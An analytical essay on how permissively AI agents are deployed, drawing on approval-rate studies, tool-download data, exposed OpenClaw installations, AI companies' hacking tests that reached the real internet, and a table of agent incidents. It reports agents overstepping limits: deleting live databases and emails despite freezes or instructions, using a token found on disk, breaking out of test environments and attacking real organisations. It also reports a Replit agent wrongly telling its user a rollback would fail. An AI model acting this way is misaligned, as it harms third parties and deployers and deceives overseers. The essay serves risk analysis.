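The company studied this with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

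On these figures, people who approve each command let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous ones, while people who have turned approvals off let through all 100, only about 16 per cent more. That gap is far smaller than the 500-fold difference in incident rates in the earlier example. If permissive deployers do have far more accidents, the main reasons are probably that their agents do more work, reach more important systems or lack other safeguards.

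The experiment may understate how careful people are with their own projects, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published it to justify a change to its product. The result may not apply to a clerk who reads each letter before it goes out, since that job differs from a programmer's clicking through dozens of technical requests. Even so, it is a good reason not to classify deployers as cautious merely because they left the approval setting on.

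Since 14 August, new sessions on several of the company's plans have run in "auto mode" unless the customer had chosen another default. In this mode, an automated check, rather than a person, reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. A session without human approvals therefore no longer shows that somebody removed a safeguard, because they may only have accepted the default.

### The tools people install

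Deployers also choose which tools their agents can use. *How are AI agents used?* tracks this using data on 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. A model sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it or act on the world, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts agreed with its classifications 81 per cent of the time.

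Tools for acting rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the 16 months. General-purpose tools, which give access to an unrestricted environment such as a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41 to 50 per cent. The number of tool packages that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The share of tools for acting rose even faster among tools published by registered companies, from 21 to 71 per cent, so hobbyists' software does not explain the trend.

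Downloads are a rough proxy for use, and the study could match only 3,854 of its 19,388 packages to download records. A system that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every job may download the same package thousands of times, while a firm that keeps its own copy may not appear in the records. The study's author cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

The data also don't record how much users let agents do without approval. A browser tool counts as one download whether the bank installs it and has a clerk approve every click or the startup installs it and requires no approvals. The study is good evidence that agents' access has widened, but it doesn't measure how many deployers combine wide access with little supervision.

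### Permissive by neglect

A small firm may give an agent too much freedom because nobody has time to write down the limits. To study this kind of neglect, Voroshilov built the Hong Kong asset manager simulation used earlier to compare incident rates. The fictional firm has a compliance consultant for two days a month and nobody in charge of security.

With vague instructions, the agent emailed ineligible people in about three times as many runs as with full instructions. (The paper's abstract reports two such runs with full instructions instead of four. The lower figure matches a version of the test in which the manager sent three insistent messages instead of six.) Under pressure, even the fully instructed agent searched for ineligible people at least once in every run, but it usually did not contact them.

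A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the individual emails, because the returns were correct and the wording was appropriate. But the firm had no right to send them to most of the recipients. The clerk at the cautious bank could miss the same mistake, because the clerk checks drafts but not mailing lists.

Voroshilov believes small firms routinely leave instructions this vague. The simulation can't show how many do, and Voroshilov calls the result "an existence proof, not a prevalence estimate". Only two runs used a second model, and Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The study is useful because it shows that a deployer can be permissive without deciding to be.

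### OpenClaw and open-weight models

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, shows how much access people will give an agent on their own initiative. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), it runs continuously, executes commands, connects to messaging services and has broad permissions over the computer. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access, but some owners put the control page directly on the public internet. In January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of these pages, through which strangers could obtain credentials and run commands (MITRE, 2026).

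Counts of exposed installations are the best available guide to how far this spread, though they depend heavily on the method. Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices, found 21,639 on 31 January. The security firm SecurityScorecard found control pages at 28,663 internet addresses, and Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that attackers could take complete control of 12,812 of the installations. By 12 February the firm's count had passed 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). The most useful figure is probably the 63,070 that Censys confirmed on 31 March, because each of those installations responded to a probe. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes this as a sharp fall from the February peak and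 partly credits security warnings. All these figures count installations rather than users, so they omit people who kept the control page private, even if they gave the agent all their passwords, and include abandoned experiments with access to nothing.

An agent program's capabilities depend on the model behind it. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by some months. If the lag is six months and the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues estimated, open-weight agents could complete tasks about a third as long as the leading agents could. That gap is large at any given time, but it would delay a permissive deployer's access to a new capability by only six months.

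### Whether typical firms are cautious

So far the bank has been the example of a typical firm, but real firms may be less careful. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 risks from AI. Among the 100 largest, 32 per cent acknowledged none. They estimated the figure for the largest 1,000 at 62 per cent, with a margin of about eight points either way. Only one of the top 100 mentioned risks from agents interacting with one another.

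A company that discloses no AI risks may still be acting to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three described precautions without naming the risk. A company might also list risks in its annual report and do nothing about them. The study measured disclosure about AI in general, mostly in documents from early 2026, so it doesn't show how closely any firm supervises its agents.

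*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 developers at IBM about the risks of the agent products they were building and what they did about them. Most of their precautions made the products less agentic. Fifteen developers limited how freely the agent could adapt, for example by replacing its own plans with a fixed workflow. Eight restricted its tools or how it could use them, and seven required a person to confirm, approve or revise its actions. The company's security team had noticed one developer's agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all the computer's other files and folders.

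These developers put risks to performance, legal compliance and customers' willingness to use the agent ahead of wider effects such as job losses. Twenty-two said that precautions added to engineering costs, and nine had postponed them because of time pressure. One described the trade-off in restricting an agent's tools: "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Fifteen described problems in components that belonged to other teams or that they considered someone else's responsibility.

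IBM is probably more careful than most firms. It has an AI ethics board, and Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on reducing agent risks. The numbers are also counts of people who raised a subject in an hour's conversation, so a developer who did not mention human approval may still have required it.

Other evidence suggests that many firms do restrict their agents. *How are AI agents used?* cites a survey in which 68 per cent of deployers did so, typically allowing ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene. But staff may not follow their firm's policy. Anthropic reports that tiresome approval requests had been pushing engineers at Gusto, one of its business customers, towards bypassing permission checks altogether, and that Gusto adopted auto mode to stop this. Anthropic is promoting the product, but its account fits the earlier suggestion that some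 permissive deployers work inside ordinary firms.

Typical firms therefore seem to be cautious about some things, for commercial reasons, and inattentive to others. Their inattention affects who is likely to cause the first harms. If a typical firm's real incident rate is ten times what its written policy would suggest, the permissive minority must be ten times as accident-prone, or ten times as numerous, to cause the same share of incidents as it would if firms' incident rates matched their policies.

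### What the data leave out

None of these sources shows how permissive the most permissive deployers are. The 99.9th percentile in Claude Code describes turns, not people. In a million turns, the 1,000 longest could come from 1,000 people who each let the agent run for a long time once, or from 50 people who each did so 20 times. The second case would be much more worrying, but the published figure would be the same.

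The most permissive users are the most likely to be missing from the data. Anthropic's data covers only its own models and leaves out the rarest uses, so it excludes someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Internet scans find that person only if the agent's control page is exposed, and records of tool downloads do not identify who installed what.

To estimate incident rates, researchers would need to know what each agent could do without approval, what it could access, how much work it did and how often it caused harm, all for the same deployer. Each source here covers one or two of these. Anthropic's joint scores for risk and autonomy come closest to combining them, but they rate groups of similar actions rather than deployers.

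## Whether the most permissive deployers have the least dangerous access

Permissive deployers could have frequent accidents without causing serious harm if their agents never had access to anything important. On this reassuring hypothesis, hobbyists risk only their own files, while the people who control hospitals, banks and power grids are careful.

There are good reasons to expect that the most permissive deployers generally have less dangerous access, though there may be exceptions. Important systems usually have owners who decide who may connect to them, and a hobbyist who asked for a hospital's patient records would not get them. An organisation that holds such records also answers to regulators, insurers and courts, so it has more to lose from a careless agent.

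### What makes access dangerous

Access is more dangerous when the systems an agent touches are more important, which Bengio and colleagues call criticality. It also depends on what the agent can do there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security staff, offers three measures of this:

- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
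- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after security controls have done their work.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before somebody else has to make a decision.

The cautious bank's agent can read sensitive information in customers' letters, but the most it can do on its own is write a draft. The startup's agent can delete every customer's records without anyone else's approval.

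Approval rules don't remove all the danger. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The approver can stop a bad message, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another route.

A deployer has dangerous access if its agents can reach a system whose failure or exposure would seriously harm other people. The hypothesis is that few permissive deployers have such access.

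### What a million agent actions show

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by business customers' agents. A Claude model scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 meant an error would have no consequences and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. It also scored the actions for autonomy, from following explicit instructions to operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and plotted each group's average scores.

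The corner of the plot with high risk and high autonomy was "sparsely populated but not empty". Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk but 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk. One group, in which agents planted hidden code to steal access keys, scored high on both, with 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many actions of this kind were security tests.

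The overall figures are also reassuring. About 80 per cent of actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, although Anthropic considers this an upper limit. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, seemed irreversible. Most of those were probably harmless, since an ordinary email to a customer counts as irreversible.

Anthropic found that most actions were low-risk, so few groups would be both high-risk and highly autonomous even if deployers ignored risk when deciding how much freedom to give their agents. If 5 per cent of groups were high-risk and 20 per cent were highly autonomous, with no connection between the two, only 1 per cent would be both. The rarity of such groups therefore does not necessarily mean that people are more careful when the stakes are higher.

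The averages can also hide high scores from individual deployers. Releasing fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy, but the average would be about the same if nine in ten of those actions scored 4.2 and the tenth scored 10. The startup with the unsupervised agent could account for some of the tens.

A deployer's actions may also fall into several groups. Suppose a clinic's agent retrieves patient records when staff ask for them and sends appointment reminders on its own. The first task would fall in a group with moderate risk and low autonomy, and the second in a group with low risk and high autonomy. Neither group combines high risk with high autonomy, yet the agent could put one patient's diagnosis in another patient's reminder. Anthropic could not link separate actions into sessions, so it could not detect such combinations.

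To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to score deployers instead of actions, using the most dangerous thing each deployer's agents can do unsupervised.

### How small an overlap is enough

Suppose that, of 100,000 deployers, 5 per cent are permissive and 10 per cent have dangerous access. If the two traits are independent, 500 of the 5,000 permissive deployers have dangerous access. If the overlap is only one-tenth as likely, 50 deployers still have both.

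If 50 deployers were both permissive and had dangerous access, the hypothesis would describe the population well, because only 1 per cent of permissive deployers would have dangerous access, compared with more than 10 per cent of the rest. A survey would probably support it too, since a random sample of 1,000 deployers would have a 61 per cent chance of including none of the 50. The expected number of such deployers would fall to one only if the combination were 500 times less likely than it would be if permissiveness and dangerous access were independent.

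Whether the 50 matter depends on how much more often they have accidents than cautious deployers with similar access. The last column gives the ratio of incident rates at which the two groups would cause equal numbers of accidents:

| Likelihood of overlap, compared with independence | Permissive deployers with dangerous access | Cautious deployers with dangerous access | Ratio of incident rates for equal numbers of accidents |
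|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 500 | 9,500 | 19 |
| One-tenth | 50 | 9,950 | 199 |
| One-hundredth | 5 | 9,995 | 1,999 |

The earlier invented example assumed that permissive deployers each have 0.5 incidents a year and cautious ones 0.001, a ratio of 500. If one in 50 incidents is severe when access is dangerous, the 50 permissive deployers would wait an average of two years for their first severe incident, and the 9,950 cautious ones would wait five. The permissive group would therefore probably have the first severe incident, even if most of its members were kept away from anything important.

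If the ratio were three, as in Voroshilov's simulated asset manager, the 50 would cause only about 1.5 per cent of accidents involving dangerous access. The hypothesis would then be right for practical purposes, and when the first severe harm happened would depend on the cautious majority.

### Employees with agents of their own

The calculation treats each organisation as a single deployer, but an employee can bring an unapproved agent into a careful organisation. The agent then has whatever access the employee has. According to OpenAI's guide, agent software on a company device may run commands, operate the browser and change files. If the agent works through the employee's login, the company's systems may not distinguish it from the employee. The guide advises companies to give agents separate identities.

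At the cautious bank, an unapproved agent using a clerk's login may be able to change customers' addresses, which the official pilot could not do. If one in 1,000 employees connected such an agent to work systems, a bank with 5,000 staff would have a 99.3 per cent chance of having at least one. Even if one in 100 of the cautious organisations in the example had such an employee, that would add about 100 cases to the original 50.

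Most of these cases would be less dangerous than the startup's, because few employees can reach everything their employer controls. If the bank requires a second person to confirm large payments, the clerk's agent cannot make one alone. System administrators and software engineers are a greater worry, because they have wide access and good reasons to use agents. The engineers at Gusto who were drifting towards bypassing permission checks were in that position, although they were using a tool their company had approved.

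It is hard to know how common unapproved agents are, because the AI Futures Project's figures for doctors and lawyers cover AI in general.

An employer's approval does not guarantee that an agent is safe either. An engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on a company forum, and the agent also posted a public reply on its own. Bonifield reported for The Verge that an employee received inaccurate advice from the agent, and that for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no right to see. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data. It described the agent as similar to OpenClaw but inside a secure development environment. Its advice still caused the exposure, so an agent's access effectively includes that of the people who might act on what it tells them.

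### Small suppliers with large customers

A supplier's size is a poor guide to its access. A payroll company with eight staff might serve 300 employers with 200 workers each, giving its agent access to the bank details of 60,000 people. Even if all the employers are cautious, the supplier has more dangerous access than most of them do, though it counts as only one of the 100,000 deployers.

Customers can limit this access through the credentials they issue. OpenAI recommends replacing long-lived or shared keys with short-lived ones that cover a single task. A supplier with eight staff may have nobody whose job is to set this up, so its customers might have to insist on it.

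Customers may give a small supplier access to dangerous AI models as well as data. Irregular is a startup that tests how well AI companies' unreleased models can hack. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and Google later confirmed that its models had too.

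Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it left internet access on by mistake and that a fictional target shared its name with a real website. It normally has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which involves thousands of simulations. It found no evidence that its customers' systems or data were affected, so the harm fell on outsiders who had no contract with Irregular and no say in its precautions.

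Irregular and its customers also seem to have had different ideas about who was responsible for which checks. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its supplier. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) cites a source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. A large customer can therefore be careful internally and still depend on a check that neither it nor its supplier carries out.

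### AI companies' tests of their own models

AI companies have access to the strongest models before anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic run hacking tests to find out what these models can do, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. This is safe only if the test environment is sealed, and in 2026 several environments were not sealed.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first case on 21 July. This prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later. The company has since found a fourth incident. Meta's statement appears in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Google's in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). By the companies' own accounts, the main incidents were:

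| Company | Who ran the agents | What the agents could reach | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI, on its research systems | Only software packages, by design, but the agents broke out onto the internet | Administrator-level control of part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the loss of some credentials and four private code repositories |
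| Anthropic, four incidents, the earliest in January 2026 | Anthropic, in test environments that Irregular built | The open internet, by mistake | Break-ins at several organisations. One model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems |
| Meta, disclosed in August 2026 (from Reuters) | Irregular, on Meta's behalf | The open internet, by mistake | A break-in at another company's service |
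| Google, May 2026 (from Xinhua) | Irregular, on Google's behalf | The open internet, by mistake | Access to three companies' systems, with no damage according to Google |

The Information reported that Meta's model also altered the other company's internal systems, a detail missing from the statement that Reuters quotes.

These companies know more about the risks of agents than almost anyone, yet in these tests they behaved like permissive deployers. Each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the company acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It didn't find the January incident until August. By 30 July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

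OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded an internal service, which OpenAI took offline on 5 July. Hacking tests resumed two days later, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected the activity that led it to identify the cause.

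The same companies were careful in other respects. Anthropic ran its tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. "Permissive" therefore describes a particular deployment more accurately than a whole company. The reassuring hypothesis depends on ranking organisations from careless to careful. AI companies would rank near the careful end, so the ranking would not identify their most dangerous deployments.

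Anthropic's first review found six incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts its rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even at those rates, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect some incidents. A hobbyist with a much higher rate per task might never run enough tasks to have one.

The incidents at the four companies are not four independent pieces of evidence, because Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one test scenario. However, Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios. In OpenAI's separate July incident, its agents broke out of an environment that Irregular had not built.

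In other tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute has since changed its procedures. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases from training and testing. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that unreleased models misused credentials and moved files online, among other things.

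### When the model decides how far to go

After the isolation failed, the damage depended partly on how the models behaved. Google says that Gemini stopped when it identified the systems as belonging to real companies, and Google does not consider the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it usually continued its attack when Anthropic reran the episode from various points. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after identifying its target as real.

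Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and acted recklessly to finish their tasks. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. A deployer that relies on the model to stop itself is therefore still taking a considerable risk.

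None of the companies' accounts suggests losses near $100 million, the lower threshold discussed earlier for a national-level event. The incidents are better evidence about access than about severe harm. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned that gaps in testing could allow a future model to compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems, but that has not happened in the incidents so far.

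The tests also differed from ordinary use because the models had instructions to break into something. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. It also found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. A hobbyist who asks a hosted model to tidy a folder is much safer than a company testing an unreleased model's hacking skills.

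Even so, the tests weaken one assumption behind the hypothesis, that an agent can reach only what its deployer has connected it to. The OpenAI agents obtained access to Hugging Face's production systems that nobody at OpenAI had given them. Anthropic's models needed only basic techniques, and Irregular says its accidental target was easy for most leading models to exploit because the site lacked common protections.

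If its model is capable enough, any agent on the open internet could reach every poorly defended system there. A hobbyist who runs such a model without the developer's safeguards, which is possible with open-weight models, may therefore have more dangerous access than the files on the laptop suggest, at least if breaking into another system would help the agent finish its task.

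## Who was running the agents in recorded incidents

If permissive deployers tend to cause the first harms, they should be responsible for many of the recorded accidents. The eight incidents compared here date from 2025 and 2026 and exclude AI companies' tests of their own models. They are well-documented cases, not a random sample, so they are better evidence of how agents come to cause damage than of how often it happens.

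### Individuals and small businesses

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for the online-software industry, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back.

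Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, lost emails to an OpenClaw agent in February 2026. She had told it to "confirm before acting", Fortune (2026) reported. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. The agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue's explanation, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, was that her main inbox was much larger, so the agent had to compress its record of the session to keep going and lost her instruction in the process. It is unclear how many emails she lost, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only that the agent reportedly "tried to delete" them.

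The following month, Claude Code deleted two and a half years of DataTalks.Club's records, along with the snapshots that its founder, Grigorev, had counted on as backups. Grigorev had let the agent run Terraform, a program that can create or delete whole cloud systems, and admitted in a post-mortem that he had "over-relied" on the agent. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

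The best-documented case happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds.

Reports differ on how the agent got access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS let the agent operate with production-level access. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential there failed, the agent searched for another and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete databases.

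Railway, which hosted the data, agrees with Crane on the main point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who was to blame. Crane says every Railway token had the same unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which to choose. In both versions, PocketOS did not knowingly give the agent the access it used.

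The two accounts also end differently because Crane wrote before the data was recovered. About 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and its customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the newer backups look unavailable. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions "significant data loss" but not the recovery.

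Lemkin, Yue and Crane had all told their agents to hold back in some way. PocketOS's project files contained rules against destructive commands. A survey might well have classified all three as cautious deployers, but their instructions depended entirely on the model complying. These are the deployers' own accounts, and people who have lost data have a reason to stress the precautions they took. Still, Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged that the agent had ignored the freeze.

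### Established companies

Amazon had a similar accident in December 2025 with Kiro, its own coding agent. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed employees. They said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which took one system down for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

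Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It says the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon's explanation is consistent with the idea that permissive deployment causes accidents, since giving an agent too much access is a form of permissive deployment.

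Meta had two incidents in the spring of 2026. One was the data exposure described earlier, which followed an internal agent's unapproved forum post. The other involved an AI assistant that helped people regain access to their Instagram accounts. An attacker could ask it to send a password-reset link for somebody else's account to the attacker's email address. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the attacks began around 17 April, and Meta notified at least 20,225 people.

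In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says the assistant worked as intended. A bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account holder. The fault may therefore have had little to do with AI. But Meta had let an automated assistant hand over accounts without a person's approval, so nobody was there to notice when the check failed. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, protected the users who had turned it on.

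In October 2026 an AI agent supposedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeats a claim from the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources that the agent had access to the production server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treats the claim as disputed. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributes the deletion to human error, saying no AI was involved, according to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026). A backup also failed, so the producers have had to edit the series again from the raw footage, and it will not air until 2027. Unless better evidence appears, this case should not count as evidence for either side.

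### The incidents compared

| Incident | Deployer | What the agent could do without approval | What it could reach | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An entrepreneur testing a product | Run commands, despite a declared freeze | A live database | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Yes, by rollback |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Established company | Change a live system without the usual two approvals | Whatever its operator could | One service in one region, reportedly for 13 hours | Yes |
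| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | An individual who works at Meta | Delete emails, despite an instruction to confirm first | Her main inbox | An unknown number of emails | Unclear |
| DataTalks.Club, March 2026 | A lone founder | Run commands that delete cloud systems | The live database and its snapshots | Two and a half years of records | Yes, in about a day |
| Meta's internal agent, March 2026 | Established company | Post on an internal forum | The forum, and indirectly the systems its readers controlled | Company and user data visible to unauthorised staff for almost two hours | Meta closed the access and says nobody mishandled user data |
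| PocketOS, April 2026 | Small software company | Run commands, despite rules against destructive ones | The whole hosting account, through a token it found | The production database | Yes, but only after customers had lost recent bookings for over a day |
| Meta's account-recovery assistant, April to May 2026 | Established company | Send password-reset links | Instagram accounts without two-factor authentication | Over 20,000 accounts, with their private messages | Meta secured the accounts, but could not undo any reading of messages |
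| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (AI involvement denied) | A production company working for a broadcaster | Unknown | The production server, according to anonymous sources | The finished edit of a series | No, although the raw footage survives |

Of the seven confirmed cases, four involve individuals or small businesses and three involve Amazon or Meta. The earliest case fits the idea that risks appear first among permissive individuals, but an Amazon case followed only five months later, and the case involving Meta's assistant affected by far the most people.

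The idea that risks arrive with the most permissive users fits these incidents better if, as with the AI companies' tests, we apply "permissive" to the deployment and not the company. In all seven cases, the agent apparently took the harmful step without a person approving it. But this evidence is partly circular, because if somebody had approved the step, we would probably call the result a human error and leave it out of a list of agent accidents. For a fair test, we would have to classify deployers by their settings before anything went wrong.

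In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its coding agent, Codex, had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that this happened most often when users had enabled full access with no sandbox to confine the agent to part of the computer and no automatic review of its actions. In those sessions the model sometimes tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. This supports a link between permissive settings and accidents, although OpenAI did not say how many users choose those settings.

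The small deployers Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane also all got their data back because a larger company's systems still held a copy. The same seems to be true of a developer whose Codex clean-up script removed nearly all of a company's three terabytes of user files. dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss* reports that the data survived. When an agent deletes files on a personal computer, as Google's Gemini CLI did to Anurag Gupta in 2025, there may be no company that holds a copy. So careful suppliers can make a permissive deployer's accident less severe than the access it gave the agent would suggest. None of the losses in the table comes near the thresholds for a national-level event.

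### What incident databases record

Larger collections of incidents exist, but none of the main public ones appears to classify incidents by type of deployer. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes three of them, run by the OECD, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and notes that all three rely on news reports. AIAAIC does record who deployed each system. A researcher could use that to separate large companies from small ones, but knowing a company's name would reveal little about how closely it supervised the agent.

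For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events and coded how independently each system acted. They describe no field for the type of deployer, and they could not establish which tools the agent had access to in any of the records.

Among the registry's records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share involving actual harm rises steadily with autonomy only when researchers' demonstrations and responsibly reported security flaws are counted. With these included, harm occurred in 8 per cent of records with an approval step, 24 per cent of those with semi-autonomous agents and 54 per cent of those with fully autonomous ones. But demonstrations and reported flaws rarely harm anyone, and they make up 23 of the 25 records with an approval step. Without them, harm occurred in both of the remaining cases with an approval step,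 40 of 52 semi-autonomous cases and 30 of 33 fully autonomous ones.

Only two of the 94 events left after removing demonstrations and reported flaws are classified as having an approval step, which may suggest that approval helps prevent incidents. However, Kumar and colleagues classify each event by the freedom the agent exercised in it, so the problem of circularity returns. Yue's agent was supposed to ask first, but would probably count as semi-autonomous because it didn't. We also don't know what share of all agents work with an approval step. If it were 2 per cent, we would expect about two cases in 94 even if approval made no difference.

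The databases also miss many incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 agent incidents, compared 20 incidents from AIAAIC with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in the title. Only six appeared in both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two rounds of trapping. If the two databases sampled independently, the same method would give about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53 incidents, of which the databases together had found 30. The true total could be higher, because both databases tend to pick up the same prominent stories, or lower, because one database may have left "agent" out of the title of an incident that both recorded. The estimate covers only incidents that reached the news.

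*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The list is useful for finding original reports, but the total doesn't show which deployers are more dangerous. Cyera also has a conflict of interest because it sells protection against this kind of damage. Kumar and colleagues disclose a similar conflict, since their employer sells security products for agents.

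### Who reports an accident

The incidents in the table became public in different ways. Lemkin, Yue, Grigorev and Crane described their own losses, and Crane asked reporters to get in touch. Unnamed employees revealed Amazon's outage. The Information learned of Meta's internal agent from company communications and an incident report. Journalists reported the Instagram attacks before Meta disclosed them in notices to state attorneys general.

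A founder who posts about a disaster may get sympathy, attention and a supplier's help. A large company has more to lose from publicity and can often repair the damage itself. If an agent at a bank deletes an internal database and the bank restores it overnight, outsiders may never find out. But journalists are more interested in famous companies' mistakes. Amazon's interruption might not have made the news if it had happened at a smaller firm, and Yue's deleted emails attracted attention largely because her job is to make AI safe.

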